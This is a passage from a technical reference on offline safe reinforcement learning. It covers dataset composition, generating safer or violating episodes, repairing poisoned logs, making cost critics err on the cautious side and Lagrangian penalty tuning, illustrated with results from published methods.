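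Liu and colleagues ran OSRL's algorithms on filtered versions of the SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym datasets. Most algorithms had lower costs when trained on more data. The safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on the amount of data, while the sequence model CDT still performed well on sparse data.

They used the region filter to make a tempting dataset by removing the high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the plot. The remaining safe episodes had low rewards, while the risky ones had high rewards. In BulletSafetyGym, policies trained on this data usually had both high rewards and high costs. When they instead removed the high-reward episodes from the high-cost half, the policies tended to be safer. The algorithms were the same in both cases, so a good safety score partly reflects how the episodes in the dataset are distributed across cost and reward.

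The outlier test falsely relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes as safe. Several algorithms got much worse. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, for example, CPQ's reward dropped sharply and its cost rose. CPQ is cautious about unfamiliar actions, but this doesn't help when a dangerous action is familiar and mislabelled as safe.

False outliers tend to appear at the top left of the plot, where cost is low and reward is high. Training also favors these episodes most, so an engineer should replay them and, where possible, recompute their cost from the recorded positions and speeds.

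### Choosing the limit

The limit for a real system should be based on how much harm people are willing to accept. If the plot has no points under that limit, the engineer needs better data or a different design, because raising the limit until training succeeds would only change what counts as safe.

A researcher comparing algorithms has more freedom, and can easily choose a limit that makes the test uninformative. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ran a useful check of this. They study how to learn a constraint from judgements about which of two episodes is safer. In their main experiments each task has its own limit, and in an additional one they set the limit to 20 for every task. The policies learned online, by trial and error in a simulator, so the results concern the effect of the limit and not learning from a log.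 The table gives the returns (total rewards) of their reference method, which uses the true costs:

| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |

On Push and Button, a cost limit of 20 left so little room for useful behaviour that returns fell to what Li and colleagues call near zero. Three of the four methods they compared had returns within 0.13 of each other on Push. They conclude that the uniform limit made the methods indistinguishable. This is true of the returns but less so of the costs, since one method still exceeded the limit, with a cost of about 28 on Push and 26 on Button.

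The same limit was too loose for the last three tasks. It allowed four times the usual cost, yet the return rose by at most 7%, so a method that ignored the usual limit would have gained little. An informative limit lies between these extremes, where the best policies within the limit should earn clearly more than doing nothing and clearly less than policies with no limit. The cost-reward plot gives a first idea of where that range is. Liu and colleagues train each algorithm at three limits per dataset, so the result depends less on one choice.

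### Generating better episodes

If the log has few good episodes under the limit, one option is to sample them more often during training. Yao and colleagues did this using weights based on both reward and cost. It worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour but not when the dataset was tempting, because reweighting cannot add episodes that were never recorded.

This is a particular problem for methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions. Yao and colleagues call a dataset tempting if the policy behind it gets more reward than the best policy within the limit, and so must break the limit. Staying close to such a dataset leads to violations. A conservative dataset comes from a policy with less reward and less cost than that best policy, so staying close to it sacrifices reward.

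Their method, OASIS, generates a new dataset with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Here the data are short sequences of states from the log. During training, the model sees the total reward and cost of each sequence, but the researchers blank out this information at random. The model therefore learns to estimate the noise both with and without a requested reward and cost. At each step of generation, it combines the two estimates:

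estimate = without request + w × (with request − without request)

A larger w makes the generated sequence follow the requested reward and cost more closely. The engineer bases the requested cost on the limit and picks a reward that is plausible given the log. Each sequence starts from a recorded state. A second network infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the reward and cost of each step. An ordinary offline algorithm, BCQ-Lag in the paper's experiments, then trains a policy on the synthetic steps.

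Yao and colleagues tested this on tempting datasets for six BulletSafetyGym tasks, with a limit of 20. When BCQ-Lag was trained on the original data, its average cost was 1.96 to 5.19 times the limit across the six tasks. With the synthetic data, its average cost was within the limit on all six, at 0.02 to 0.89 times the limit. Reward fell only slightly on the circling task with a car, from 0.79 to 0.76 of the highest recorded value. On the running task with a drone, it fell from 0.76 to 0.13, which is close to reward collapse. On the circling task with a ball, a synthetic dataset less than 2% the size of the original was enough to train a good policy.

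Each average covers three training runs, so some runs that exceeded the limit don't show up in these figures. On the car's circling task, the mean cost was 0.89 and the standard deviation was 0.59, which is too much variation around that mean for all three runs to have stayed within the limit.

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained policy can exceed the limit. It is a sum of error terms, for the diffusion model, the inferred actions and the policy's distance from the synthetic data, multiplied by

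2C / (1 − γ)

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor. With C at 1 and γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so errors adding up to just 0.05 would allow an excess of 10. The bound explains which errors matter, but it is unlikely to certify a policy. The cost labels are a further weakness, because the network that supplies them learned from the same log and may miss hazards that the log doesn't contain.

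### Generating the missing violations

A log can also lack the costs that would show which states are dangerous. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The recording then ends in a state with no cost, although the robot would have crashed a moment later without the supervisor. This state is not feasible, but a learning algorithm cannot detect this from a log that contains only zero costs.

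Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, address this by generating violations in a learned simulator. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

1. A large language model receives a description of the state variables and the safety rule, and writes a cost function in code. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule, for example by counting states close to an obstacle as violations.
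2. The function has to flag every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples. It must also flag a share of the safe data that lies within a preset range, so that it is neither too lax nor too strict. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
3. Several networks learn from the log to predict the next state.
4. Starting from recorded states, the policy acts in this learned simulator for a few steps, with some noise added to its actions. The method keeps only the sequences that end up containing a violation.
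5. The cost critics learn from both the log and these sequences. The reward critic and the policy's own updates use only the log's states and actions, so errors in the simulator do less damage to them.

The strict cost function also limits how much the simulator's errors build up, because violations that begin a little before the actual collision take fewer simulated steps to reach.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks from DSRL, after removing all the unsafe data except 100 samples per task for checking the cost function. They added PROCO to three existing algorithms: FISOR and LSPC, which aim to avoid every violation, and CAPS, which switches between policies. In the table, they count a cost of 1 or less as safe.

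| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

FISOR relies on examples of unsafe states, and when trained on a log without violations, it was unsafe on every task (first row). Adding PROCO fixed most of these failures, making FISOR safe on 15 tasks. On five of those, however, its normalised reward was 0.03 or less, so some of the improvement comes from policies that do almost nothing.

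PROCO's benefit also depends on violations being scarce in the dataset. When Xue and colleagues restored 10%, 20% and 50% of the unsafe data, FISOR was still much safer with PROCO than without it. With all of it restored, PROCO still reduced cost but gave up some reward, so the choice depended on which mattered more. In the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict, longer simulated sequences made the policy less safe. Policies were also less safe when the language model was DeepSeek R1 rather than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

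### Poisoned data

False labels can also be deliberate. In a data-poisoning attack, someone adds misleading episodes to the log so that the trained policy behaves badly. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) simulates this by training a policy to cause as much cost as possible, recording its episodes, and relabelling them with zero cost and high reward. These episodes made up 5% or 15% of the final dataset. They resemble DSRL's false outliers, but the attacker keeps their reward similar to that of the clean data, so they may not stand out on the cost-reward plot.

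Safe-RULE is designed to remove the influence of poisoned episodes from a policy that has already learned from them. It requires the engineer to know which episodes are poisoned. On the clean data, the critics continue their normal training. On the poisoned data, training pushes their predicted reward below the 30th percentile of the reward targets in the clean data and their predicted cost above κ + σ, where σ is a safety margin. The push fades once a prediction has passed its threshold.

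If the remaining training loss for cost on the poisoned data is at most ε, the margin σ guarantees that at most a fraction ε/σ of the poisoned steps still have a predicted cost within the limit. With a loss of 0.1 and a margin of 2, that fraction is at most 5%. The guarantee covers the critic's predictions, not the cost that the policy incurs.

The policy then learns from the corrected critics, with a weight on forgetting that grows while the poisoned data still look safe. In the poisoned states, the objective rewards the policy for choosing actions that the cost critic predicts will have a high cost. Jiang and colleagues intend this to move the policy away from the poisoned behaviour, but it is hard to see why a car that actually reaches one of those states should prefer such an action.

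The measured results are nevertheless mostly good. These are total costs and rewards per episode on PointGoal, a navigation task, with 5% poisoned data:

| Algorithm | Cost, before → after | Reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 31.1 → 17.5 | 13.9 → 18.3 |
| BEAR-Lag | 208.0 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 9.5 |
| CPQ | 42.1 → 4.7 | 0.1 → 12.6 |
| COptiDICE | 64.3 → 17.1 | 14.2 → 12.7 |

When 15% of the data was poisoned, CPQ's cost fell only to 21.9 and its reward stayed at 0.1. The repair took 5.5 minutes for CPQ on this task, while retraining on only the clean data took 132 minutes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired policy may not fully match a retrained one.

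For most safety-critical uses, retraining seems the better choice. Safe-RULE and retraining both require the engineer to find the poisoned episodes first, and two hours of computing matters less than the risk that the policy may retain some of the attacker's influence. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes retraining from scratch as the gold standard for removing data, and studies attacks in which the removal procedure activates a backdoor, a harmful behaviour hidden in the policy. A fast repair is more useful as a stopgap, or where retraining takes weeks.

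Finding the poisoned episodes is the harder part. *BAFFLE* (2022), an earlier study of backdoors in offline data, found that existing defences may fail to detect them, and advises developers not to use datasets from untrusted third parties. So an engineer should know who recorded each part of a log and who could have changed its labels.

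## Making cost estimates err on the safe side

A cost critic makes errors even when the log is varied and its labels are correct. It may overestimate costs as often as it underestimates them, but the underestimates affect the policy more, because training under a cost limit steers the policy toward actions with a low predicted cost. Some of those predictions are accurate, but others are low only because the critic has underestimated the cost.

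### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Suppose a car can choose among ten actions that all have a true future cost of 10. The critic's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of the ten estimates still averages only about 3.8, so a policy that picks the action with that estimate seems to have about 6 units to spare under a limit of 10, when it has none.

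In general, the lowest of N such estimates averages

μ − c(N) · σ

where μ is the true cost, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and c(N) grows slowly with N. It is about 1.54 for ten actions and 2.51 for a hundred, so with a hundred actions the lowest estimate averages roughly zero. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, gives this formula for the lowest of N critics' estimates of one action, and the arithmetic is the same for one critic's estimates of N actions. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a real policy searches among far more than a hundred actions. Neighbouring angles share much of their error, though, which weakens the effect.

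This effect is stronger when the log covers some actions better than others. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10. One is common in the log, and its cost estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The other is rare, and its error has standard deviation 8. The rare action has a 27% chance of an estimate below 5, while the chance for the common action is less than one in a million. An action that looks unusually safe to the policy is therefore likely to be rare in the log.

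### How the error spreads

A critic learns from its own predictions. Each Bellman update moves the predicted cost of an action towards a target, which is the recorded cost of the step plus γ times the predicted cost of the next action. If the policy chooses that next action partly because its predicted cost is low, the target is too low. The critic then learns a lower prediction, which lowers the target for the previous step, and so on back through the episode.

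If selection lowers the prediction by δ at every step, the total underestimate settles at

γδ / (1 − γ)

With δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this is 9.9, nearly all of a limit of 10. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages: taking the minimum of estimates whose errors average zero produces an underestimate, and repeated updates can build these underestimates into a large bias.

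### Why cost should err high and reward low

Reward critics have the opposite problem, because a policy chosen for high reward selects actions whose reward the critic has overestimated. But if every reward estimate is 50 too high, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, so the policy still makes the same choice. Costs are compared with a limit, so an action with a true cost of 14 passes a limit of 10 if every cost estimate is 5 too low. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward critic can be wrong as long as it preserves the order of the actions, while underestimating cost can make the policy unsafe.

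The comparison with a fixed number is also sensitive to scale. DRCORL, the method of Guo and colleagues, converts the critic's discounted prediction into a cost per episode by multiplying it by (1 − γ) and by the episode's length. With γ at 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the multiplier is 10, so an error of 1 in the critic's average prediction changes the estimated episode cost by 10, which equals the cost limit in their main experiments.

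Reward errors still matter because they are rarely uniform. A large overestimate for one unfamiliar action can move it to the top of the ranking. It is therefore safer to estimate reward low and cost high, so that a lack of data makes an action look worse on both counts. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies both corrections. Its analysis requires a different condition for each critic. The reward estimates of unsafe actions must fall below those of safe ones, while the cost estimates of suspect actions must rise above a stated threshold.

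### Using the cautious end of several critics

The simplest correction is to train two critics from different random starting points and use the larger cost and the smaller reward:

cost estimate = max(Q₁, Q₂)

reward estimate = min(Q₁, Q₂)

FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, does this. Its cost critics predict the worst future violation rather than the total cost, but the same reasoning applies. If the true cost is 10 and two estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4, the larger estimate averages 12.3 and the smaller averages 7.7.

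Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates is standard practice for reward, so it is easy to do the same for cost by mistake, which makes cost look too low. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called QPT, which uses pairs of critics to reduce overestimation. Their printed formula takes the smaller of the two in the target for cost as well as for reward. For cost, this adds to the underestimate that selection already causes. The code may differ from the printed formula.

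QPT nevertheless kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. One likely reason is that its policy mainly imitates recorded actions, so it is less able to exploit a critic's errors. QPT's targets also sum the recorded costs of several steps before adding a prediction, so a biased prediction passes through fewer updates. For each task, Hu and colleagues report the highest-reward configuration among those whose measured cost met the limit. This selection can compensate for a biased critic, but it requires measuring cost in the simulator, which an engineer with only a log can't do.

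An ablation of QPT, which tests the method with parts added or removed, suggests that even a biased cost critic can be useful. Starting from a version without critics, the test added a penalty on predicted cost during training. On a driving task with hard roads and dense traffic, normalised cost fell from 0.94 to 0.14 and reward rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. On a task with a hopping robot, cost fell from 0.65 to 0.22, but reward also fell, from 0.54 to 0.15. Such a penalty works if the critic ranks actions correctly by cost. QPT also uses the cost critic when it acts, to discard actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining allowance, and for this the size of the prediction matters as well as the ranking. The ablation switches the whole penalty on or off, so it does not show what the larger critic would have changed.

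With more than two critics, one can add a chosen multiple of their disagreement to the average prediction. DRCORL uses

cost estimate = mean(Q₁, …, Q_E) + k · SD(Q₁, …, Q_E)

where E is the number of critics, SD is the standard deviation of their predictions, and k sets the degree of caution. Guo and colleagues use four critics and a k of 2. If the critics predict 6, 7, 9 and 10, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the estimate is 11.2. The average would have passed a limit of 10, but the cautious estimate does not.

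The same formula covers twin critics, because the larger of two numbers is exactly their mean plus one standard deviation, and the smaller is their mean minus one. FOCAL uses the larger estimate, which corresponds to k = 1. QPT's cost target, as printed, uses the smaller, which corresponds to k = −1.

DRCORL uses the cautious cost estimate to choose whether each policy update aims to raise reward, lower cost, or do both. The method first trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy, and penalises the new policy for departing from it. At each update, it then compares the estimated episode cost with the limit. Early in training, it aims only to raise reward if the estimate is more than 20% below the limit, and only to lower cost if the estimate is more than 20% above. In between, it averages the reward and cost updates, and if they conflict, it first removes from each the part that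 works against the other. The 20% margins shrink to zero as training proceeds.

Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with six other methods on four DSRL tasks in which robots run under a speed limit. It was the only method within the cost limit on all four, with normalised costs between 0.00 and 0.89 and normalised rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as costly, met the limit on three, but on two of these its reward was 0.08 or lower. DRCORL also stayed within the cost limit when they set it to 10, 20 and 30. But they did not vary k, and the method has several other safeguards, so the results do not show how much the cautious estimate contributes.

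For that estimate, DRCORL averages the predicted cost over states drawn from the log, assuming they resemble the states that matter for the new policy. If the new policy takes the car into more dangerous places, the average leaves those places out, and no value of k fixes this.

### Raising the cost of suspect actions

Another approach changes how the critics learn. DRCORL does this too, by adding a second term to the training loss of its cost critics:

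loss = (c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² − α · Q(s, ã)

The first term pulls the prediction towards its Bellman target. The second, weighted by α, rewards a higher predicted cost for ã, the action the policy would choose. The first term limits this increase if the log contains many actions like ã, but if the log contains none, the estimate rises unchecked.

Tao and colleagues aim the push more precisely, at actions that look unsafe or unfamiliar. Their method, FASP, finds them as follows:

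1. It gives every recorded step a score, the largest discounted cost within the next few steps. With their discount of 0.95, a cost of 1 that lies ten steps ahead gives a score of about 0.6.
2. It trains a generative model to produce pairs of states and actions that go with a requested score and a requested remaining cost.
3. A classifier, trained on the scores, picks out the generated pairs that are probably unsafe.
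4. To find unfamiliar pairs, FASP requests scores and costs just outside the range in the log. It passes the results through the generative model again and keeps the pairs that the model reproduces badly.

The cost critics then have to fit the Bellman targets while keeping their average prediction over all these suspect pairs above a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Tao and colleagues show that each update then becomes

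new estimate = Bellman target + (λ/2) · (g/d)

where g is how often a pair appears among the generated suspects and d is how often it appears in the log. The addition is small for well-recorded actions and large for rare ones. It also spreads in the same way as an error. If λ is 2 and g/d is 0.05 at every step, the estimate ends up 5 too high with γ at 0.99. An ordinary action that leads to a suspect one ten steps later takes on about 90% of the suspect action's increase.

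The formula is less helpful for the actions that matter most. If a pair never appears in the log, d is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Because the threshold applies to an average, very high predictions for some suspect pairs can also offset low predictions for others.

Across nine DSRL tasks, FASP's average cost was only 8% of the limit, and its average reward was 0.72. The only two methods with higher average rewards, 0.74 and 0.76, exceeded the limit on average. Tao and colleagues also varied the score above which an action counts as unsafe. A lower threshold flags actions further ahead of a violation. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost:

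| Score threshold | Car driving in circles | Point robot reaching goals | Ant-like robot under a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03, 2.40 | 0.97, 4.50 | 1.21, 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.89, 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62, 0.00 | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The first steps down the table reduce cost a lot. After that, cost is so low that it can barely fall further and only reward changes, until the ant-like robot gets none. The best threshold also differs by task. The car does best at 0.75, while the two robots need 0.50 to meet the limit. Tao and colleagues did not run FASP without the raised cost estimates, so its good results may be partly due to the additional generated data.

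### Learning only from recorded actions

A critic can also avoid unfamiliar actions altogether during training by using expectile regression. An expectile minimises the squared distance to the data, as an ordinary average does, but it gives more weight to errors on one side, so it moves towards the highest or lowest values.

FOCAL uses this for its critics of future violations. To decide whether a car can still avoid a violation, it needs the value of the safest action in each state. Taking the minimum over all possible actions would include unrecorded ones, with the selection problem described above. FOCAL instead learns a value V for each state from the recorded actions, with the loss

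w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where w is ω if V is above Q and 1 − ω if V is below it, and ω lies between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the recorded actions in a state have predicted costs of 2, 6 and 10, equally often. V is the ordinary average, 6, when ω is 0.5. It falls to about 3.1 when ω is 0.9, and approaches 2, the predicted cost of the lowest-cost recorded action, as ω approaches 1. For reward, FOCAL reverses the weights, so V moves towards the highest value among the recorded actions.

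The selection effect remains, because a low expectile still favours low estimates, including those that are low by mistake. But it selects among actions whose outcomes are in the log, so training can correct their estimates. FOCAL also computes the expectile from the larger of the two critics' estimates. Even so, the paper reports that its critics class some unsafe actions as safe, and that their accuracy depends on how well the log covers situations close to a violation. For future work, it suggests using an uncertainty estimate to penalise actions that the log covers poorly.

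Expectiles keep actions that aren't in the log out of the critic's training, but the policy may still propose such actions when it acts or when it trains on the critics' gradients.

### How much caution to add

The three actions from the comparison of constraints and switches show what k does. Treat the disagreement among the critics as the standard deviation, and keep the limit at 10:

| k | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Chosen action |
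|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 5.5 | B |
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 6 | C |
| 5 | 17 | 46 | 10 | C |
| 6 | 18 | 54 | 11 | None |

Any k above 0.5 and up to 5 results in choosing C, while with a smaller k, B also passes. At k = 6, nothing passes, even though the critics' estimates of C's cost are nearly equal, at about half the limit.

If no action passes, some methods take the one with the lowest estimate, which here is still C. An excessive k can do more harm in training. DRCORL works only on reducing cost while its cost estimate is too high, so it might never return to improving reward. The policy would then drift towards reward collapse.

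The margin's effect also depends on where it is added. DRCORL adds k standard deviations only when it compares the estimate with the limit. If a method adds the margin inside every Bellman target, the margin accumulates over the episode. By the formula for spreading errors, a margin of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9 when γ is 0.99, which can make a harmless policy appear to break a limit of 10.

With k at 2 and normally distributed errors, the adjusted estimate for a single action falls below its true cost only 2.3% of the time. Selecting among many actions also makes this confidence level less reliable. Suppose an action has a true cost of 12, and the critics' estimate has a standard deviation of 4, which they calculate correctly. The action passes a limit of 10 about 31% of the time with k at 0, and 0.6% of the time with k at 2. But if the policy can choose among a hundred such actions with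 independent errors, at least one passes 46% of the time even with k at 2.

The best evidence on varying k comes from Upadhyay, whose method, UNIQ, deals only with reward and therefore subtracts k standard deviations. It does so inside the Bellman targets. The scores below are from simulated robots, and higher is better. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" logs contain what a policy recorded while it was learning:

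| k | Hopper, medium | Hopper, replay | Walker2d, medium | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |

Raising k from 0 to 1 improved the hopping robot's results with one log and made them much worse with the other. The robot and the task are the same in both columns, so a good k depends on the data and may not suit another log.

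### Calibrating caution with held-out data

UNIQ tries to solve this by setting a scale for the critics' disagreement. A standard deviation of 0.5 may be large on one task and negligible on another. Upadhyay therefore uses conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from errors on data that the model did not train on:

1. Set aside 20% of the log.
2. For each step in it, compute the Bellman error |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, where r is the recorded reward and V is the average prediction of the ensemble.
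3. Sort these errors and take a high percentile, q.
4. In each state, divide the ensemble's standard deviation by q. Call the result u.
5. Use u to set the expectile for that state. If u is well below 1, the expectile is high and the reward estimate is optimistic. If u is well above 1, the expectile is low and the estimate is cautious.

If q is the 90th percentile, a new step from the same source has a Bellman error of at most q with probability at least 90%. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the new step is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means it could equally well have been one of them. But the guarantee covers the Bellman error, while UNIQ applies q to the ensemble's disagreement. Upadhyay acknowledges that q acts as a common scale factor and that it provides no guarantee for individual states.

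UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs on nine tasks, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the fixed-expectile method it builds on. Heavier methods with more critics scored up to 92.9. In an ablation on four tasks, removing the calibration lowered the average from 59.4 to 45.2, mostly because the score on the hopping robot's replay log fell from 59.3 to 16.1.

The same ablation also tested a version with one ensemble member. Its standard deviation is always zero, so u cannot distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones, yet it still averaged 59.1, practically the same as the full method. With five members, disagreement was higher and the average fell to 47.2. The ablation used a single run for each setting, and two rows that seem to have the same settings differ by 8 points on one task. It gives only weak evidence that disagreement identifies the states that need caution, though it is good evidence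 that a badly scaled penalty hurts performance.

Applying the idea to cost would mean adding the margin instead of subtracting it. UNIQ has no cost critic, so its results don't show how well this would work.

### Does disagreement track the real error?

Disagreement among critics reveals only the errors they do not share. If four critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2. If all four estimates are 5 too low, their average is also 5 too low and their disagreement is zero.

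Critics trained on cost data are quite likely to share errors, because in many logs nearly every step has a cost of zero. In an unfamiliar state, they may all agree on a cost near zero. In Zhang's power network, disagreement between critics correlated moderately with extra cost, which suggests that disagreement is somewhat informative, but not enough to choose k without a test.

The Bellman error is a poor test on its own. Suppose a cost critic is 5 too low in every state. Both sides of the Bellman relation are then too low, and with γ at 0.99 the mismatch changes by only 0.05. An engineer would hardly notice it, although the policy's cost could be half a limit of 10 higher than predicted. Comparing predictions with the total cost of whole episodes reveals this kind of bias:

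1. Set aside complete episodes. Splitting the log by individual steps puts near-identical moments on both sides, which makes the critics look better than they are.
2. Train an ensemble of cost critics on the rest to predict the cost of continuing with the behaviour policy, since the held-out episodes contain only that policy's outcomes.
3. At several points in each held-out episode, compare the predicted cost with the discounted cost that actually followed. Single outcomes are partly luck, so compare averages over groups of similar predictions.
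4. Look separately at the lowest tenth of the predictions. If they average 2 and the actual costs average 6, the selection effect is already visible.
5. Group the predictions by disagreement and check whether the average error grows from one group to the next. If it doesn't, a larger k mostly adds caution in the wrong places.

The same held-out episodes can be used to choose k. For each episode, subtracting the cost predicted at the start from the actual cost, then dividing by the critics' standard deviation, gives the k that would have just covered that episode. With 199 episodes and a tolerance of 5%, conformal calibration selects the 190th smallest of these values. If it is 3.4, a k of 2 is too low for that tolerance. The selected k allows for chance variation in episode costs as well as the critics' errors, so it is stricter than a limit on average cost requires.

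This holds only for new episodes from the same behaviour policy. A trained policy visits different states and favours actions with low cost estimates. Upadhyay mentions a form of conformal calibration that reweights the held-out data to match a new distribution, but it requires knowing how much more often the new policy reaches each state, which is hard to estimate from a log. Withholding one kind of situation from training, as when testing a switch, gives a rough idea of how the critics behave outside their data. A critic whose estimates are too low on held-out episodes is likely to be worse for a policy trained to minimise those estimates, so it is best to fix the critic before training the policy.

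## Training with an adaptive penalty on cost

The simplest way to use a reasonable cost critic is to subtract a multiple of cost from reward. Nobody knows the right multiple in advance, so Lagrangian methods start with a guess and adjust it during training.

### From a cost limit to a penalty

Write R(π) and C(π) for a policy's average total reward and cost per episode. The Lagrangian combines them with the limit:

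L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − κ)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. Training adjusts the policy to maximise L and adjusts λ to lower it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ can make L arbitrarily low. If the policy is within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. So only a policy within the limit can keep L high for every λ.

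The slope of L with respect to λ is κ − C(π). Taking a small step downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĉ − κ))

where Ĉ is the estimated cost and η is a step size. The penalty rises when estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

With the three driving policies from the first table in this reference, a limit of 10, correct cost estimates and η = 0.05, the fast policy scores highest at λ = 0. Its cost of 40 is 30 over the limit, so λ rises to 1.5. The careful policy now scores highest, and because its cost of 8 is 2 under the limit, λ falls by 0.1 per round. After three rounds λ is 1.2, the fast policy scores highest again, and λ rises to 2.7. From then on, each round of the fast policy is followed by 15 rounds of the careful policy.

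The average cost over this cycle is (15 × 8 + 40) / 16 = 10, exactly the limit. This is why Le and colleagues keep the policies from all rounds and draw one at random. Methods that train neural networks usually keep only the last policy, which in this example might be the fast one.

### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings using control theory. The plain update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, and such a controller tends to overshoot. In one of their simulated tasks, with a limit of 200, cost and penalty oscillated throughout training, with the penalty a quarter of a cycle behind. They added two terms, which gives a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

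λ = K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest change in cost)

The result again cannot go below zero. The first term reacts immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The last term reacts to cost that is still rising.

OSRL uses this controller with gains of 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001. If the estimated cost jumps from 10 to 14 and stays there, the three terms start at 0.4, 0.012 and 0.004, so nearly all of λ initially comes from the proportional term. After 100 updates, the accumulated term has grown to 1.2 and λ is 1.6.

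Stooke and colleagues trained policies online, by trial and error, and found that the extra terms damped the oscillations and reduced violations. *Saute RL* (2022), which also studied online training, found no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. The benefit seems to depend on the task.

### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

BCQ and BEAR are reward-only methods that keep an offline policy near the recorded actions. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones and lets the policy adjust each proposal only slightly. BEAR lets the policy choose any action but penalises the distance between the policy's distribution of actions and the recorded one.

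BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost critic and a multiplier, λ, to these methods. At each step, they update both critics from the log, move the policy towards actions for which predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost is high, then update λ from the cost critic's predictions. Liu and colleagues trained them with cost limits of 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, where episodes are longer.

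Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) built both methods as baselines in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* and called the approach naive. They objected that the two requirements can conflict, because a policy that stays close to a log with many reckless drives will be reckless too. Removing those drives resolves the conflict but also discards high-reward stretches that a good policy could have reused.

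BEAR-Lag has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the policy broke the two constraints in turn, and each time the corresponding multiplier rose, until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

The multiplier's update uses estimated cost, so an error in the estimate affects the policy. With the limit still at 10 and η at 0.05, suppose the policy's true cost is 14 but the critic estimates 9. The update lowers λ by 0.05 per round although the policy is violating the limit, and the weaker penalty encourages more risk. If the critic stays 5 too low, λ stops falling only when the estimate reaches 10, at a true cost of 15.

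Now suppose the true cost is 8 and the estimate is 15. The policy already meets the limit, but λ still grows by 0.25 per round, and the policy gives up reward to reduce cost further. If the critic stays 7 too high, this continues until the true cost is 3. If the critic predicts more than 10 even for a parked car, λ never stops growing and reward eventually has almost no effect on training, which leads to reward collapse.

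An engineer can often spot an overestimate of cost in the training record, because λ climbs while the estimated cost barely moves. An underestimate is harder to catch because the run looks successful, with estimated cost within the limit, a small penalty and rising reward.

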